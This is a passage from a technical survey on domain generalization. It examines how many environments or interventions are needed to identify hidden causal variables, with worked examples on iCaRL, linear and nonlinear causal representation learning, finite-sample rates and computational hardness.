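where b_l is a constant. This is the nonlinear counterpart of subtracting one class average from another in ISR-Mean. Each value of u beyond the reference gives one linear equation in the nk statistics. With nk + 1 values whose differences in λ are linearly independent, we can solve for all of them:

T(z) = A·T̂(ẑ) + c.

The two models therefore agree on the statistics up to an invertible matrix A and a shift c. Under further smoothness conditions, A only reorders the hidden variables and transforms each one separately. This holds when k is at least 2, or when k is 1 and the statistic is not monotonic, as with z². The main exception is Gaussian variables whose means change but whose variances don't, where the recovered variables can be various linear mixtures of the true ones. Recovering such mixtures is still useful for domain generalization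 because it turns a nonlinear problem into a linear one.

### Counting labels and environments

Two zero-mean Gaussian variables with changing variance give n = 2 and k = 1, so the theorem requires three values of u. Variances of (1, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 2) satisfy the condition, but (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4) do not, because both natural parameters always change by the same amount. With this second set, any rotation of the two variables leaves them independent at all three values of u.

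In domain generalization, u can be the pair of label and environment, so two labels in E environments give 2E values of u. The table shows the resulting counts for Gaussian variables whose means and variances both change (k = 2).

| Hidden variables | Values of u needed | Environments with two labels, at best | Environments if label and environment effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
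| 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 21 | 11 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1,001 | 2,000 |

In the last column, each natural parameter is the sum of a label term and an environment term, so two labels and E environments give only E independent differences instead of 2E − 1. The best case has n + 1 environments, similar to the d_s + 1 of ISR-Mean, but n also counts the invariant features.

These counts are sufficient, but the theorem does not show that they are necessary. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) has a similar condition with 2n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable, and describes it as its only assumption that is not weak or natural. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) replaces the minimum number of values with a restriction on the mixing, under which each hidden variable affects only some of the observed ones.

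### Features that never change

The theorem requires every natural parameter to vary, but the natural parameters of an invariant feature depend only on the label. In the Gaussian model of the earlier sections, the variance of an invariant feature doesn't depend on the label either, so one of its natural parameters is constant and the condition fails regardless of the number of environments. Dropping the constant parameter fixes this for a single invariant feature, but with two labels the mean vector of several invariant features takes at most two values, so it varies only along one line. In general, C classes allow at most C − 1 linearly independent differences between the natural parameter vectors of the invariant features.

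We can avoid this problem by comparing environments within one class. Suppose we consider only models in which, given the label, the invariant block has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the spurious block. Subtracting one environment from another then cancels the invariant terms, as in ISR-Cov, and leaves only the statistics of the spurious block. With k·d_s + 1 environments whose differences are linearly independent, the true spurious block is a one-to-one function of the recovered one.

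That is enough for prediction. The log-odds of the label given x are a constant plus one term from the invariant block and one from the spurious block. Two models that fit the data have the same total, and they have the same spurious term because their spurious blocks carry the same information. Their invariant terms must therefore also be the same, which gives the optimal invariant predictor. If only the means of the spurious features shift, k is 1 and the number of environments required is d_s + 1, as for ISR-Mean.

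*Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) also separates invariant from changing variables. It shows that a learner first recovers the changing variables as a block, which is all that domain generalization requires, and then recovers them individually as it sees more distributions.

### iCaRL

In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) apply the identifiable VAE to domain generalization in a method called invariant causal representation learning (iCaRL). They define invariance differently from the Gaussian model. Some hidden variables directly cause the label, and the probability of the label given those causes is the same in every environment. The distribution of the causes can change between environments, and so can its natural parameters. Under this definition, a stable effect of the label, such as a reliable symptom of a disease,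 doesn't count as invariant.

The original identifiable VAE assumes that the hidden variables are independent given u, which fails when a label has two causes. Suppose either of two faults can set off an alarm. Among the cases where it rings, the absence of one fault makes the other more likely, even if the faults are otherwise unrelated. Lu and colleagues therefore use a joint distribution given label and environment:

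p(z | y, e) = Q(z)/Z(y, e) · exp(T(z)·λ(y, e)).

Here T contains at least two statistics for each hidden variable, such as z and z², and also the outputs of a neural network. The network takes all the hidden variables as input, so it can represent dependence between them. The proof relies on the network's mixed second derivatives being zero almost everywhere, which holds because ReLU activations make the network piecewise linear. Since Z(y, e) is now intractable, the method learns λ and T by score matching, which compares gradients of log densities and so doesn't need Z.

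The theorem identifies the hidden variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. It requires one more distinct label-environment pair than there are entries in T, which include the network's outputs. Lu and colleagues point out that the environment is unnecessary if the labels alone supply enough values. The hidden variables could then be recovered from a single environment, but this would not show which of them are stable, so the method must get that information from the causal graph.

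#### Choosing the direct causes

iCaRL tests every pair of recovered variables for dependence, with and without conditioning on the label. If dependence increases after conditioning, as with the two faults, it treats both variables as direct causes. A separate procedure handles labels with only one cause. The method then fits a classifier to the selected causes. For a new example, whose label is unknown, it searches for hidden values from which the decoder would produce the observed data.

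The guarantee is that, with unlimited data, this predictor has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all environments that preserve the relation between the label and its causes. But the selection rule can fail under the stated assumptions, because the graph allows one variable to be an effect of both the label and one of its causes. For example:

- two independent causes, z_1 and z_2, each have variance 1;
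- the outcome y is z_1 + z_2 plus noise of variance 1;
- a third variable is z_1 + 0.2y plus noise of variance 0.25.

The correlation between z_2 and the third variable is 0.15, but given y it is −0.43. Because conditioning on y strengthens the dependence, iCaRL would select the third variable as a cause although it is an effect. A classifier would then use it, since it carries extra information about y, and would become less accurate if the coefficient 0.2 changed in a new environment. The guarantee therefore needs a stricter graph or a better selection rule.

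#### Experiments

Lu and colleagues tested iCaRL on two image datasets with misleading colors and on VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four collections. In the colored datasets, color agrees with the label at the same rates as in the earlier shape-and-color example, so the correlation reverses in the test. The table lists test accuracy alongside the number of label–environment pairs the theorem requires for a model of each size.

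| Dataset | ERM | IRM | iCaRL | Pairs required | Pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digits) | 10% | 63% | 69% | 66 | 4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 22% | 55% | 74% | 66 | 4 |
| VLCS | 77% | 78% | 82% | at least 101 | 15 |

These were strong results in 2021. On the clothing images, iCaRL came within about one percentage point of the 75% ceiling set by label noise. But the identification theorem can't explain these results, because none of the datasets came close to having the number of label-environment pairs it requires. The models for the colored images had ten hidden variables with two statistics each and 45 network outputs, or 65 entries in all, while two labels and two training environments give only four pairs.

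The results are less favorable in a simulation with known hidden variables. The outcome had variance 1 and equaled its single cause exactly. A second hidden variable was the outcome plus noise, whose standard deviation was 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in the test. When the hidden variables were mixed nonlinearly, the mean squared test error was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. Always predicting zero would have scored about 1. When the mixing was linear, ERM and IRM had no measurable error, while iCaRL scored 1.01, about the same as always predicting zero.

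### Two auxiliary environments for an observed causal system

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, proved that far fewer environments suffice for a different problem. In their setting, each observed variable is a function of its direct causes and its own hidden noise. The functions are the same in every environment, and only the noise distributions change. One base environment and two sufficiently different auxiliary ones are enough to determine which variables cause which. Under a further technical condition, these environments also determine the noises, up to a separate transformation of each.

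The proof again subtracts log densities, which cancels the terms that depend only on the functions. For each variable, it takes the gradient of the difference in log density between the base environment and each auxiliary one, then divides one gradient by the other. If a variable affects no others in the system, its ratio depends only on its own noise and is independent of all other variables. The procedure finds such a variable, removes it, and repeats.

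"Sufficiently different" has two parts:

- For every variable, the gradient difference between the base and the second auxiliary environment must be nonzero almost everywhere.
- For every variable that has effects, the ratio must also depend on the noise of some other variable. Otherwise it could look like a variable with no effects.

The earlier variances illustrate what the second part excludes. Suppose one variable causes another, and both have Gaussian noise with mean zero. If the noise variances are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4) in the three environments, both ratios are constant and the direction of causation cannot be determined. If they are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 2), the cause's ratio depends on both noises, and the direction can be determined from this dependence.

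The result depends mostly on the other assumptions. The causal graph must have no cycles, the map from noises to variables must be invertible, and no hidden variable may affect two observed ones. Most importantly for domain generalization, the causal variables must be observed. A table of clinical measurements might meet this condition, but the pixels of a scan would not, because each pixel mixes several hidden causes. Every noise must also shift, including the noise in the label, which invariant prediction often assumes is fixed.

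In simulations with 3,000 examples from each of three environments, Montagna and Locatello's algorithm got about 10% of the causal links in the wrong order with 3 variables and about 30% with 20. Four methods that use a single environment did no better than random ordering. Montagna and Locatello offer the algorithm as a check on the theory and haven't tested it on real data.

### Checking the assumptions and the fitted model

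The number of label–environment pairs is easy to check, and the iCaRL experiments show that results can look promising even with far too few pairs. It is harder to check whether the pairs differ in the right way, because the natural parameters belong to hidden variables. The proof by Khemakhem and colleagues provides a partial test. If their conditions hold and the fit is exact, the matrix of parameter differences in the fitted model must also be invertible. A nearly singular matrix is therefore a warning, but an invertible one proves little, since a wrong model can have one too. Montagna and Locatello show that, in their setting, it is possible to detect from the data when some noises have not shifted.

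Other assumptions are harder to check from the data. If two different hidden states produce the same image, the mixing has lost information, but the user cannot detect this from any number of images. The proofs also assume that the user knows the number of hidden variables and the form of their distributions.

Even when all of this holds, a fitted model may miss the identified solution. The consistency theorem for the identifiable VAE assumes that the encoder can represent the exact distribution of the hidden variables given the data, and that training finds the global maximum. In practice, the encoder usually outputs a Gaussian with independent components, which only approximates that distribution, and gradient descent can stop at a local maximum. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the theorem gives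 no guidance on how much data practitioners need.

The model can nonetheless work well under favorable conditions. Khemakhem and colleagues simulated five hidden variables over 40 time periods, with 1,000 examples per period. The average correlation between true and recovered variables was above 0.95, while three other types of VAE failed. The theorem requires only 6 periods for one statistic per variable, or 11 for two, so the test gives little evidence about performance near the minimum.

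Nobody can compute that correlation for real images, because the true hidden variables are unknown. Lu and colleagues instead measured how closely the variables learned in different training runs on Colored MNIST matched each other. They matched much more closely for iCaRL than for the alternatives. That is evidence of a stable solution, but runs based on the same wrong assumptions can also produce the same wrong answer.

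Recovering the variables in the training environments also doesn't ensure that the decoder is accurate elsewhere. With unlimited data, a Gaussian produces examples everywhere, which determines the mixing over the whole space. But a finite sample has no examples in the regions that Rosenfeld and colleagues use to construct their misleading predictor. The iCaRL simulation tested such a region by raising the noise from at most 2 in training to 100. This may be why its error was so large even though the recovered variables had closely matched the true ones.

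## Environments as interventions on hidden causes

The identifiable VAE assumes that the hidden variables are independent once the label and environment are known. In practice, they often affect one another. For example, if a hospital scans its sickest patients in bed, severity affects posture, and both affect the image. Causal representation learning tries to recover such variables from the data, together with the graph of which ones cause which. It treats each environment as an intervention that changes the mechanism behind one or more hidden variables and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

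A *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, as when a hospital assigns posture at random. An *imperfect* (or soft) intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes without necessarily removing the dependence, as when a hospital raises the level of severity above which it keeps patients in bed. An intervention can have one target or several. If a hospital has a new rule about posture and also sicker patients, two mechanisms have changed. The targets may be known or unknown, and they are usually unknown when the variables are hidden.

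### One intervention per variable in linear models

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022), Squires, Seigal and colleagues model each hidden variable as a linear function of its direct causes plus independent noise, and the observed data as an unknown linear mixture of the hidden variables. With d hidden variables, they need at most d + 1 environments, made up of one observational environment (with no intervention) and one perfect single-target intervention on each variable. These are enough to recover the variables, the graph and the targets, up to relabelling and rescaling.

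With fewer, two different causal accounts can fit the same data. Let z_1 be severity and z_2 how upright the patient is, with z_2 = −z_1 + noise, and let the data be x_1 = 2z_1 − 2z_2 and x_2 = −z_1 + 2z_2. Severity and the noise both have variance 1 in hospital 0. In hospital 1 the variance of severity is 1/4. The covariance matrices of the data are then

[[20, −16], [−16, 13]] and [[8, −7], [−7, 6.25]].

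Two independent variables, u_1 = z_1 and u_2 = z_1 + z_2, produce the same matrices through a different mixture. Data from these two hospitals therefore can't show whether severity affects posture.

### Why one intervention per variable is enough

The proof subtracts *precision matrices*, the inverses of the covariance matrices. For any data point x and precision matrix Θ, xᵀΘx in this model is the sum of the squared noise terms, each divided by its variance. Each hidden variable contributes one term, and an intervention changes only its target's term.

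Add a hospital 2 that assigns posture without regard to severity, with variance 1/4. The sums are:

- hospital 0: z_1² + (z_1 + z_2)²
- hospital 1: 4z_1² + (z_1 + z_2)²
- hospital 2: z_1² + 4z_2²

Subtracting hospital 0's quadratic form from hospital 1's leaves 3z_1². This is a single square, so the difference between the two precision matrices has rank 1. Every entry of that difference is 3, which corresponds to 3(x_1 + x_2)², and x_1 + x_2 is severity. Subtracting hospital 0's form from hospital 2's leaves 4z_2² − (z_1 + z_2)². This difference has rank 2 because posture has a cause, severity, which appears in the old term, (z_1 + z_2)², but not in the new one, 4z_2².

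For any number of variables, the argument runs as follows.

1. Subtract the observational precision matrix from each of the others. A difference of rank 1 belongs to a variable with no hidden causes, and gives that variable up to scale.
2. Project out the directions found so far and look for another difference whose remaining part has rank 1. This happens exactly when all the direct causes of its target have been found. Since the graph has no cycles, there is always such a target until none are left.
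3. The new direction, together with the earlier ones, spans a space that contains the target variable. In the environment that intervenes on it, the target is uncorrelated with every variable found earlier. Only one direction in the space has this property, so it must be the target.
4. Regress each variable on those found before it, using the observational data. The nonzero coefficients are the causal links.

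In the example, step 3 finds the combination of x_1 and x_2 that is uncorrelated with severity in hospital 2. This combination is x_1/2 + x_2, which is posture. Squires and colleagues use a matrix factorization for this step instead. Neither version needs Gaussian noise, because both use only covariances. The rank pattern also shows which environment is observational and which environments share a target, so the learner doesn't need to be told.

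Step 3 requires perfect interventions. After an imperfect intervention, the target variable still depends on its causes, and the learner can't separate it from them. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), one imperfect intervention per variable recovers each variable only up to a linear combination with its ancestors (its direct and indirect causes).

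Squires and colleagues also prove that d single-target interventions are necessary in the worst case, by extending the two-hospital example to any number of variables. In practice, the harder requirement is probably that each environment has only one target. Squires and colleagues give the example of exposing cells to different small molecules, each of which would have to disrupt a single mechanism completely. They concede that many molecules are not this selective and suggest filtering for those that are. This filtering would not work for hospitals, because two hospitals rarely differ in only one respect.

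### Nonlinear mixing

Images are nonlinear mixtures of severity and posture. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same d + 1 environments are enough for any smooth mixing function that loses no information. The hidden variables must still have linear causal relations, and their noise must now be Gaussian.

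The proof compares log densities between environments, so the unknown mixing cancels, as it did for the identifiable VAE. In the hospital example, the log density of an image in hospital 1 minus its log density in hospital 0 is a constant minus 1.5z_1², whatever the mixing. In general, the difference is a quadratic function of the hidden variables with rank 1 or 2 (plus a linear term if the intervention also shifts the mean). Buchholz and colleagues use the shape of these functions to show that any two models that fit the data are related by a linear map. The linear theorem then completes the proof.

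For 1,000 hidden variables this requires 1,001 environments, against 2,001 combinations of label and environment in the exponential-family theorem. The hidden variables may also cause each other. What pays for this is the strict form of the interventions and of the hidden model, and Buchholz and colleagues give counterexamples for what happens without them:

- If the noise can have any distribution, the hidden variables are no longer identifiable.
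- An intervention that fixes its target at a constant is not enough here, although it can be in linear models.
- If every intervention changes only the noise of a variable that has causes, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

The last of these is consistent with Montagna and Locatello's recovery of a graph from changes in noise alone, because they observe the causal variables directly. When the variables are hidden, a learner can treat the noises themselves as the hidden variables and move all the causal relations into the mixing.

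### Pairs of interventions without a parametric model

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops the linear Gaussian model as well. Its result requires two different perfect interventions on each of the n hidden variables, for a total of 2n environments, but doesn't require observational data. The user must know which environments form a pair, but not which variable each pair targets.

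In both environments of a pair, the density of the data is a product of the mechanisms and a factor for the mixing. The main step is to divide one density by the other, which cancels everything except the two versions of the target's mechanism, so the ratio depends on the target alone. For example, if posture has mean 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, with variance 1 in both, the log of the ratio is posture minus 1/2. Any other model that fits the data must give the same ratio, and in that model too the ratio can depend on only one variable. If the ratio always rises or always falls with the target, then the target and that variable are one-to-one functions of each other. Repeating this for every pair identifies every variable up to a one-to-one transformation.

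Allowing "unknown targets" relaxes the assumptions less than it sounds. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) points out that knowing which single-target interventions share a target is the same as knowing the targets up to relabelling. The user has this knowledge when there is exactly one pair of interventions per variable. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists later results for perfect interventions that do not require known pairs.

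For two hidden variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only observational data and one perfect intervention on each variable, provided the original and changed mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, need at most one intervention per hidden variable for any number of variables. However, their result is mainly about the graph and assumes a structure called a measurement model.

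### Many targets at once

All these counts grow in proportion to the number of hidden variables, and for single-target interventions the lower bound of Squires and colleagues rules out slower growth. Fewer environments can be enough if each one changes many variables at once. For causal variables that are observed, *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables, and in the worst case necessary, if each experiment can randomize any number of them.

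Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, obtain a logarithmic count of environments for hidden variables when the intervention targets are unknown. Their model is x = Bz, with linear causal relations among the d hidden variables in z and no measurement noise. The noise driving the hidden variables can have any distribution. Each intervention fixes all its targets at zero.

A variable that is constant within an environment contributes nothing to the covariance of the data there, so the data vary only along combinations of the columns of B that belong to the untouched variables. Lee and colleagues use this fact in three steps.

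1. For every group of environments, find the directions of variation that they share. The number of shared dimensions equals the number of variables untouched in all of them. These numbers together determine the targets.
2. For each variable, take all the environments that leave it untouched and find the directions they share. If only one direction is left, it is the variable's column of B.
3. Use B to compute the hidden variables, then find the graph from observational data recorded at two noise levels. The ratio of the two noise variances must be different for every variable.

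### Eight variables and their codes

Step 2 needs more than a different pattern of interventions for each variable. Suppose there are eight variables and three environments, and each variable has a different three-digit code whose kth digit is 1 if environment k intervenes on it. Variable 011 is untouched only in environment 1, but that environment also leaves 000, 001 and 010 untouched. The learner therefore finds a four-dimensional space and can't tell which direction in it belongs to 011. With these codes, step 2 can isolate only 000.

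Distinct codes are therefore not enough. Lee and colleagues require that for any two variables, some environment intervenes on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first. One remedy is to add three environments with the opposite targets, which makes six. Five are enough if each variable is a target in exactly two:

| Variable | Three-digit code | Targeted in these two of five environments |
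|---|---|---|
| a | 000 | 1, 2 |
| b | 001 | 1, 3 |
| c | 010 | 1, 4 |
| d | 011 | 1, 5 |
| e | 100 | 2, 3 |
| f | 101 | 2, 4 |
| g | 110 | 2, 5 |
| h | 111 | 3, 4 |

The learner uses environments 3, 4 and 5 to find the column for variable a. Environment 3 leaves a, c, d, f and g untouched. Of these, environment 4 leaves a, d and g untouched, and environment 5 leaves only a.

Four environments can't satisfy the condition for eight variables, because at most six patterns are possible. In general, K environments allow as many variables as there are ways to choose half of the environments (rounding down if K is odd). Thirteen environments allow 1,716 variables, which is enough for 1,000, and 23 are enough for a million.

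The observational data at two noise levels add two more distributions. Eight variables then need a total of seven environments, compared with nine for single-target interventions, so the reduction is small unless d is large.

| Result | Mixing | Hidden causal model | Environments for 1,000 hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | 1,001 |
| Buchholz and colleagues | nonlinear | linear, Gaussian | 1,001 |
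| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | nonlinear | any | 2,000, in known pairs |
| Lee and colleagues | linear | linear | 15, most with many targets |

Lee and colleagues call their count optimal because Eberhardt and colleagues showed that on the order of log d experiments can be necessary even with observed variables and known targets. This lower bound applies to finding the whole causal graph, not to merely separating invariant from spurious features, which ISR-Cov can do with two environments.

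### Designed overlap and random variation

Iterative feature matching needs a number of environments that is logarithmic in the number of spurious dimensions, because random variation at least halves those dimensions in each round. When environments are interventions on hidden causes, the number of usable on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of environments, so a few environments can give every variable its own pattern.

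According to the abstract of *Beyond identifiability*, the targets "need not be carefully designed in advance", and with random targets the number of environments needed still grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. If each environment independently set each of 1,000 variables to zero with probability one half, 65 environments would satisfy the condition with at least 99% probability, which is five times as many as a good design needs.

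The independence matters more than the design. If every change of scanner affects brightness and resolution together, the two have the same pattern in every environment, and step 2 can never separate them. The random variation that feature matching assumes would separate them, because it changes brightness and resolution by different amounts.

The method of Lee and colleagues also requires that the targets not vary at all. If a little variation remains, the data vary in all d directions in every environment, and the method can no longer use the directions shared by a group of environments to identify the variables that group left unchanged. Switching off a gene may come close to meeting this requirement, and Lee and colleagues mention experiments that perturb several genes at once. Data from different hospitals don't meet it, because patients' posture still varies within each hospital.

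### What finite data add

With finite samples, two estimated spaces almost never share a direction exactly, so Lee and colleagues count directions that are nearly shared. Let p be the number of observed coordinates, n the total number of examples, split about evenly between environments, and r the largest number of variables that any intervention leaves untouched. If the columns of B are not too close to being linearly dependent, the typical error in a column is at most of the order of

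√(r log(pn)/n)

with probability at least 1 − 1/(pn). Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data. For single-target interventions, the one earlier error bound that Lee and colleagues cite falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much.

The graph is harder to recover. The guarantee requires the weakest causal coefficient to be larger than a constant times d√(log(pn)/n). The paper doesn't give the constants, but if we ignore them, estimating the columns of B with an error of 0.1 would take about 1.3 million examples for 1,000 hidden variables and 10,000 observed coordinates. Detecting causal coefficients of 0.1 would take about three billion, so finding enough examples may be harder than finding fifteen environments.

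### From hidden variables to predictions

After recovering the hidden variables, we still have to decide which ones a classifier should use so that it works in new environments. This is harder than dealing with their unknown order and scale, which the classifier can handle by adjusting its weights.

Suppose z_1 has variance 1 and causes the outcome y, which is z_1 plus noise of variance 1. The outcome in turn causes z_2, which is y plus noise of variance 1. The best predictor from both variables is the average of z_1 and z_2, with a mean squared error of 0.5, while the best predictor from z_1 alone has an error of 1. If a new environment removes y's effect on z_2 but keeps the variance of z_2 the same, the first predictor's error rises to 2, the same as always predicting the mean of y, while the second predictor's error stays at 1.

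Under iCaRL's rule of predicting only from the label's direct causes, z_1 is the safe choice in the graph. In the linear Gaussian model, however, the label causes all the features, so this rule would leave nothing to predict from. That model instead assumes that the mechanisms by which the label causes some of the features never change.

This assumption conflicts with the counts above, which require interventions on every hidden variable, including the invariant ones. If no environment intervenes on an invariant feature, the theorems don't guarantee that the learner can separate it from its hidden causes. Methods that only separate a stable block from a changing one fit this case better, and they give a predictor directly.

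### Whether the recovered model holds for new actions

In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) raise the more general objection that identifying a causal model does not ensure that it correctly predicts what happens when someone acts on the system. In their counterexample, two hidden variables A and B have variance 1 in every environment, and the learner observes a linear mixture of them in the first three.

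| Environment | Mean of A | Mean of B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Action 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3 (not in training) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Actions 1 and 2 are perfect interventions on A and B, so the theorem of Squires and colleagues applies, and the learner correctly finds that A causes B. According to this model, an intervention that raises the mean of A to 1 raises the mean of B to 0.5. Action 3 gives A the same distribution as action 1 does, but the mean of B is 1.

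Jørgensen and colleagues accept that action 3 can be described as an intervention on more than just A, because it also shifts B. But they point out that if we decide what an action intervened on only after seeing whether the prediction came true, no experiment can count against the model. Every causal model that fits the observational data, including one in which B causes A, would then pass every test.

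The alternative is to fix the rule in advance, for example by counting any action that changes the distribution of A as an intervention on A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model's predictions hold under a rule of this kind if every possible action has a single target. But this assumption covers every action anyone might take, and the training environments can't establish it.

The problem is worse when a recovered variable combines several real quantities. In another of their examples, one type of cholesterol raises a heart disease score by 2 per unit and another lowers it by 1. In the observational data, the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol. An action that raises the total by one unit can raise the score by 2 or lower it by 1, depending on which type it raises, so "raising total cholesterol" has no single effect on the score.

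I think this objection leaves the identifiability theorems intact but limits the guarantees they can provide for domain generalization. ISR and IFM rely on a similar assumption, that new environments will change only the spurious features, and recovering the causal graph doesn't remove the need for such an assumption. In the first example, a predictor of B from A has a mean squared error of 0.75 in the observational environment and 1 under action 3, and no amount of further data from the three training environments would reveal the difference.

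## Limits from finite data, computing time and unseen domains

The environment counts in the earlier sections assume unlimited data from each environment and apply only to new environments that follow the same model as the training data. Most of the proofs behind them also ignore computing time. Without these simplifications, two environments or a logarithmic number of them can be too few, or can be enough in principle but useless in practice.

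### Data and diversity

Zhou and colleagues measure how far an estimated invariant subspace is from the true one by subtracting one projection matrix from the other and adding up the squared entries. The result is 0 for a perfect estimate and 2 for a single direction at right angles to the correct one. With n examples from each of E environments, the best possible estimator has an expected error of the order of

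k(d − k)/(nE),

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and k the number of invariant ones.

This rate assumes that the environments are diverse enough. To show how diversity matters, Zhou and colleagues use the earlier model in which environments change only the label's effect on the spurious features, so the separation γ is the largest difference in that effect for any one feature. The critical number of examples per environment is

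n* = C·k(d − k)/(Eγ²),

where C doesn't depend on E or γ. With fewer than half of n*, no estimator can guarantee an error below a certain constant. With more than twice n*, some estimator has an error of at most the order of k(d − k)/(nEγ²).

With two invariant and eight spurious dimensions, k(d − k) = 16. The paper doesn't give C, so the table uses C = 100 for illustration.

| | Environments | γ | Critical number per environment | Critical number in total |
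|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few and diverse | 10 | 1 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Many and similar | 100 | 0.1 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| Even more, equally similar | 1,000 | 0.1 | 160 | 160,000 |

The total is the same in the last two rows because E cancels when we multiply n* by the number of environments, so spreading the data over more environments doesn't reduce it. Making the environments ten times more similar raises the total a hundredfold.

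Diversity reduces the amount of data needed, but not the minimum number of environments. The theorem also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the environment-difference matrix F to be at least a constant times γ², so F must have full rank, which takes nine environments in this example.

The theorem doesn't prove that the error drops suddenly at n*, although Zhou and colleagues call the change there a phase transition. The upper bound falls only in proportion to 1/n and is still a constant at 2n*, so the error could decline smoothly.

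### What the rate assumes

The result holds under four regularity conditions:

- The data are Gaussian, and the outcome is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio between fixed limits.
- The variance of the data in every direction lies between two positive constants.
- Tilting the subspace slightly away from the correct one makes its relation to the outcome vary between environments, by at least a constant times the square of the tilt. No distant subspace comes close to being invariant.
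- The likelihood of the data varies smoothly with the subspace, and the average example carries at least a fixed amount of information about every possible tilt.

Zhou and colleagues say that they assume the last two conditions and don't derive them in general. The guarantee depends heavily on these conditions. Suppose there are two invariant features and one spurious feature, which the label affects with strength γ in the first environment and not at all in the other E − 1. F is then (E − 1)γ², which easily passes the eigenvalue test. But only data from the first environment can show which feature is spurious, so the error stays at the order of 1/(nγ²) however many environments like the others we add. The fourth condition excludes this case, because the average example carries less information as E grows. For someone with one unusual hospital and 99 similar ones, the relevant sample size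 is therefore the number of scans from the unusual hospital, not the total.

In this formula, the number of examples needed per environment falls toward zero as environments are added, whereas Zheng derives a fixed minimum. I don't think that minimum is justified. The derivation rearranges an upper bound on the error, which can show that an amount of data is enough but not that less would fail. The proof of the bound also assumes that one classifier trained on pooled data does at least as well, on average, as the best separate classifier for each domain. If half the domains label the same inputs the opposite way from the other half, the separate classifiers can be perfect while any single classifier is wrong half the time.

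### A hardness result for two environments

The estimators that reach the optimal rate may have to search through all possible subspaces, which can take exponential time. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that, if another problem is hard, no algorithm can succeed in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

In that other problem, a sampler produces pairs (Z, Y). The outcome Y depends on the many coordinates of Z only through v·Z, where v is a hidden direction with few nonzero entries. Zhou and colleagues assume that an exhaustive search can find v from a moderate number of examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it even roughly. They then turn this problem into one with several environments.

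1. In each environment e, draw pairs (Z, Y) from the same sampler.
2. Add one spurious feature, W = μ_e·Y + noise, with a different μ_e in each environment.
3. Give the learner Z, W and Y, and ask for the direction v.

Anyone can add W to the original data without knowing v, so a fast algorithm for the new problem would also solve the old one. Two environments with different values of μ_e are enough for the proof.

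Identifying and discarding the spurious variable W is the easy part of this problem. If μ_e is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, and Y and the noise are independent Gaussians with variance 1, then the covariance between W and Y is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. With 1,000 examples from each environment, a learner can quickly detect this difference because it is about nine times its standard error.

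That leaves Z, whose relation to Y is the same in both environments. Any predictor that uses only Z will do equally well in a new environment with a different μ_e. Such a predictor may be inaccurate because v is hard to find, but finding v would be just as hard with one environment and no spurious feature. In the theorem, every direction other than v counts as spurious, including directions in Z that are stable but don't help predict Y. The theorem therefore shows that learning a good predictor can be hard, but gives no reason to think that removing unstable features is hard.

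Support for the assumption about the sampler is also limited. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem, which is the task of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026). But Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their assumption follows from the hardness of planted clique.

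The assumption can't hold for linear Gaussian data, because the expected value of Y is then proportional to v·Z and ordinary least squares finds v. With 1,000 independent coordinates of variance 1, equal amounts of signal and noise, and 100,000 examples, the typical error is about 10% of the length of the true coefficient vector. Any hard cases must lie outside the linear Gaussian model, which most of the environment counts are based on.

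### When invariance itself is hard to find

In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove a hardness result in which the difficulty comes from invariance. The learner observes the features directly rather than as mixtures, so it only has to choose a set of variables. A set is invariant if the best linear predictor of the outcome from its variables has the same coefficients in every environment and those coefficients are not all zero.

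Even with two environments and exact covariances, deciding whether any such set exists is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

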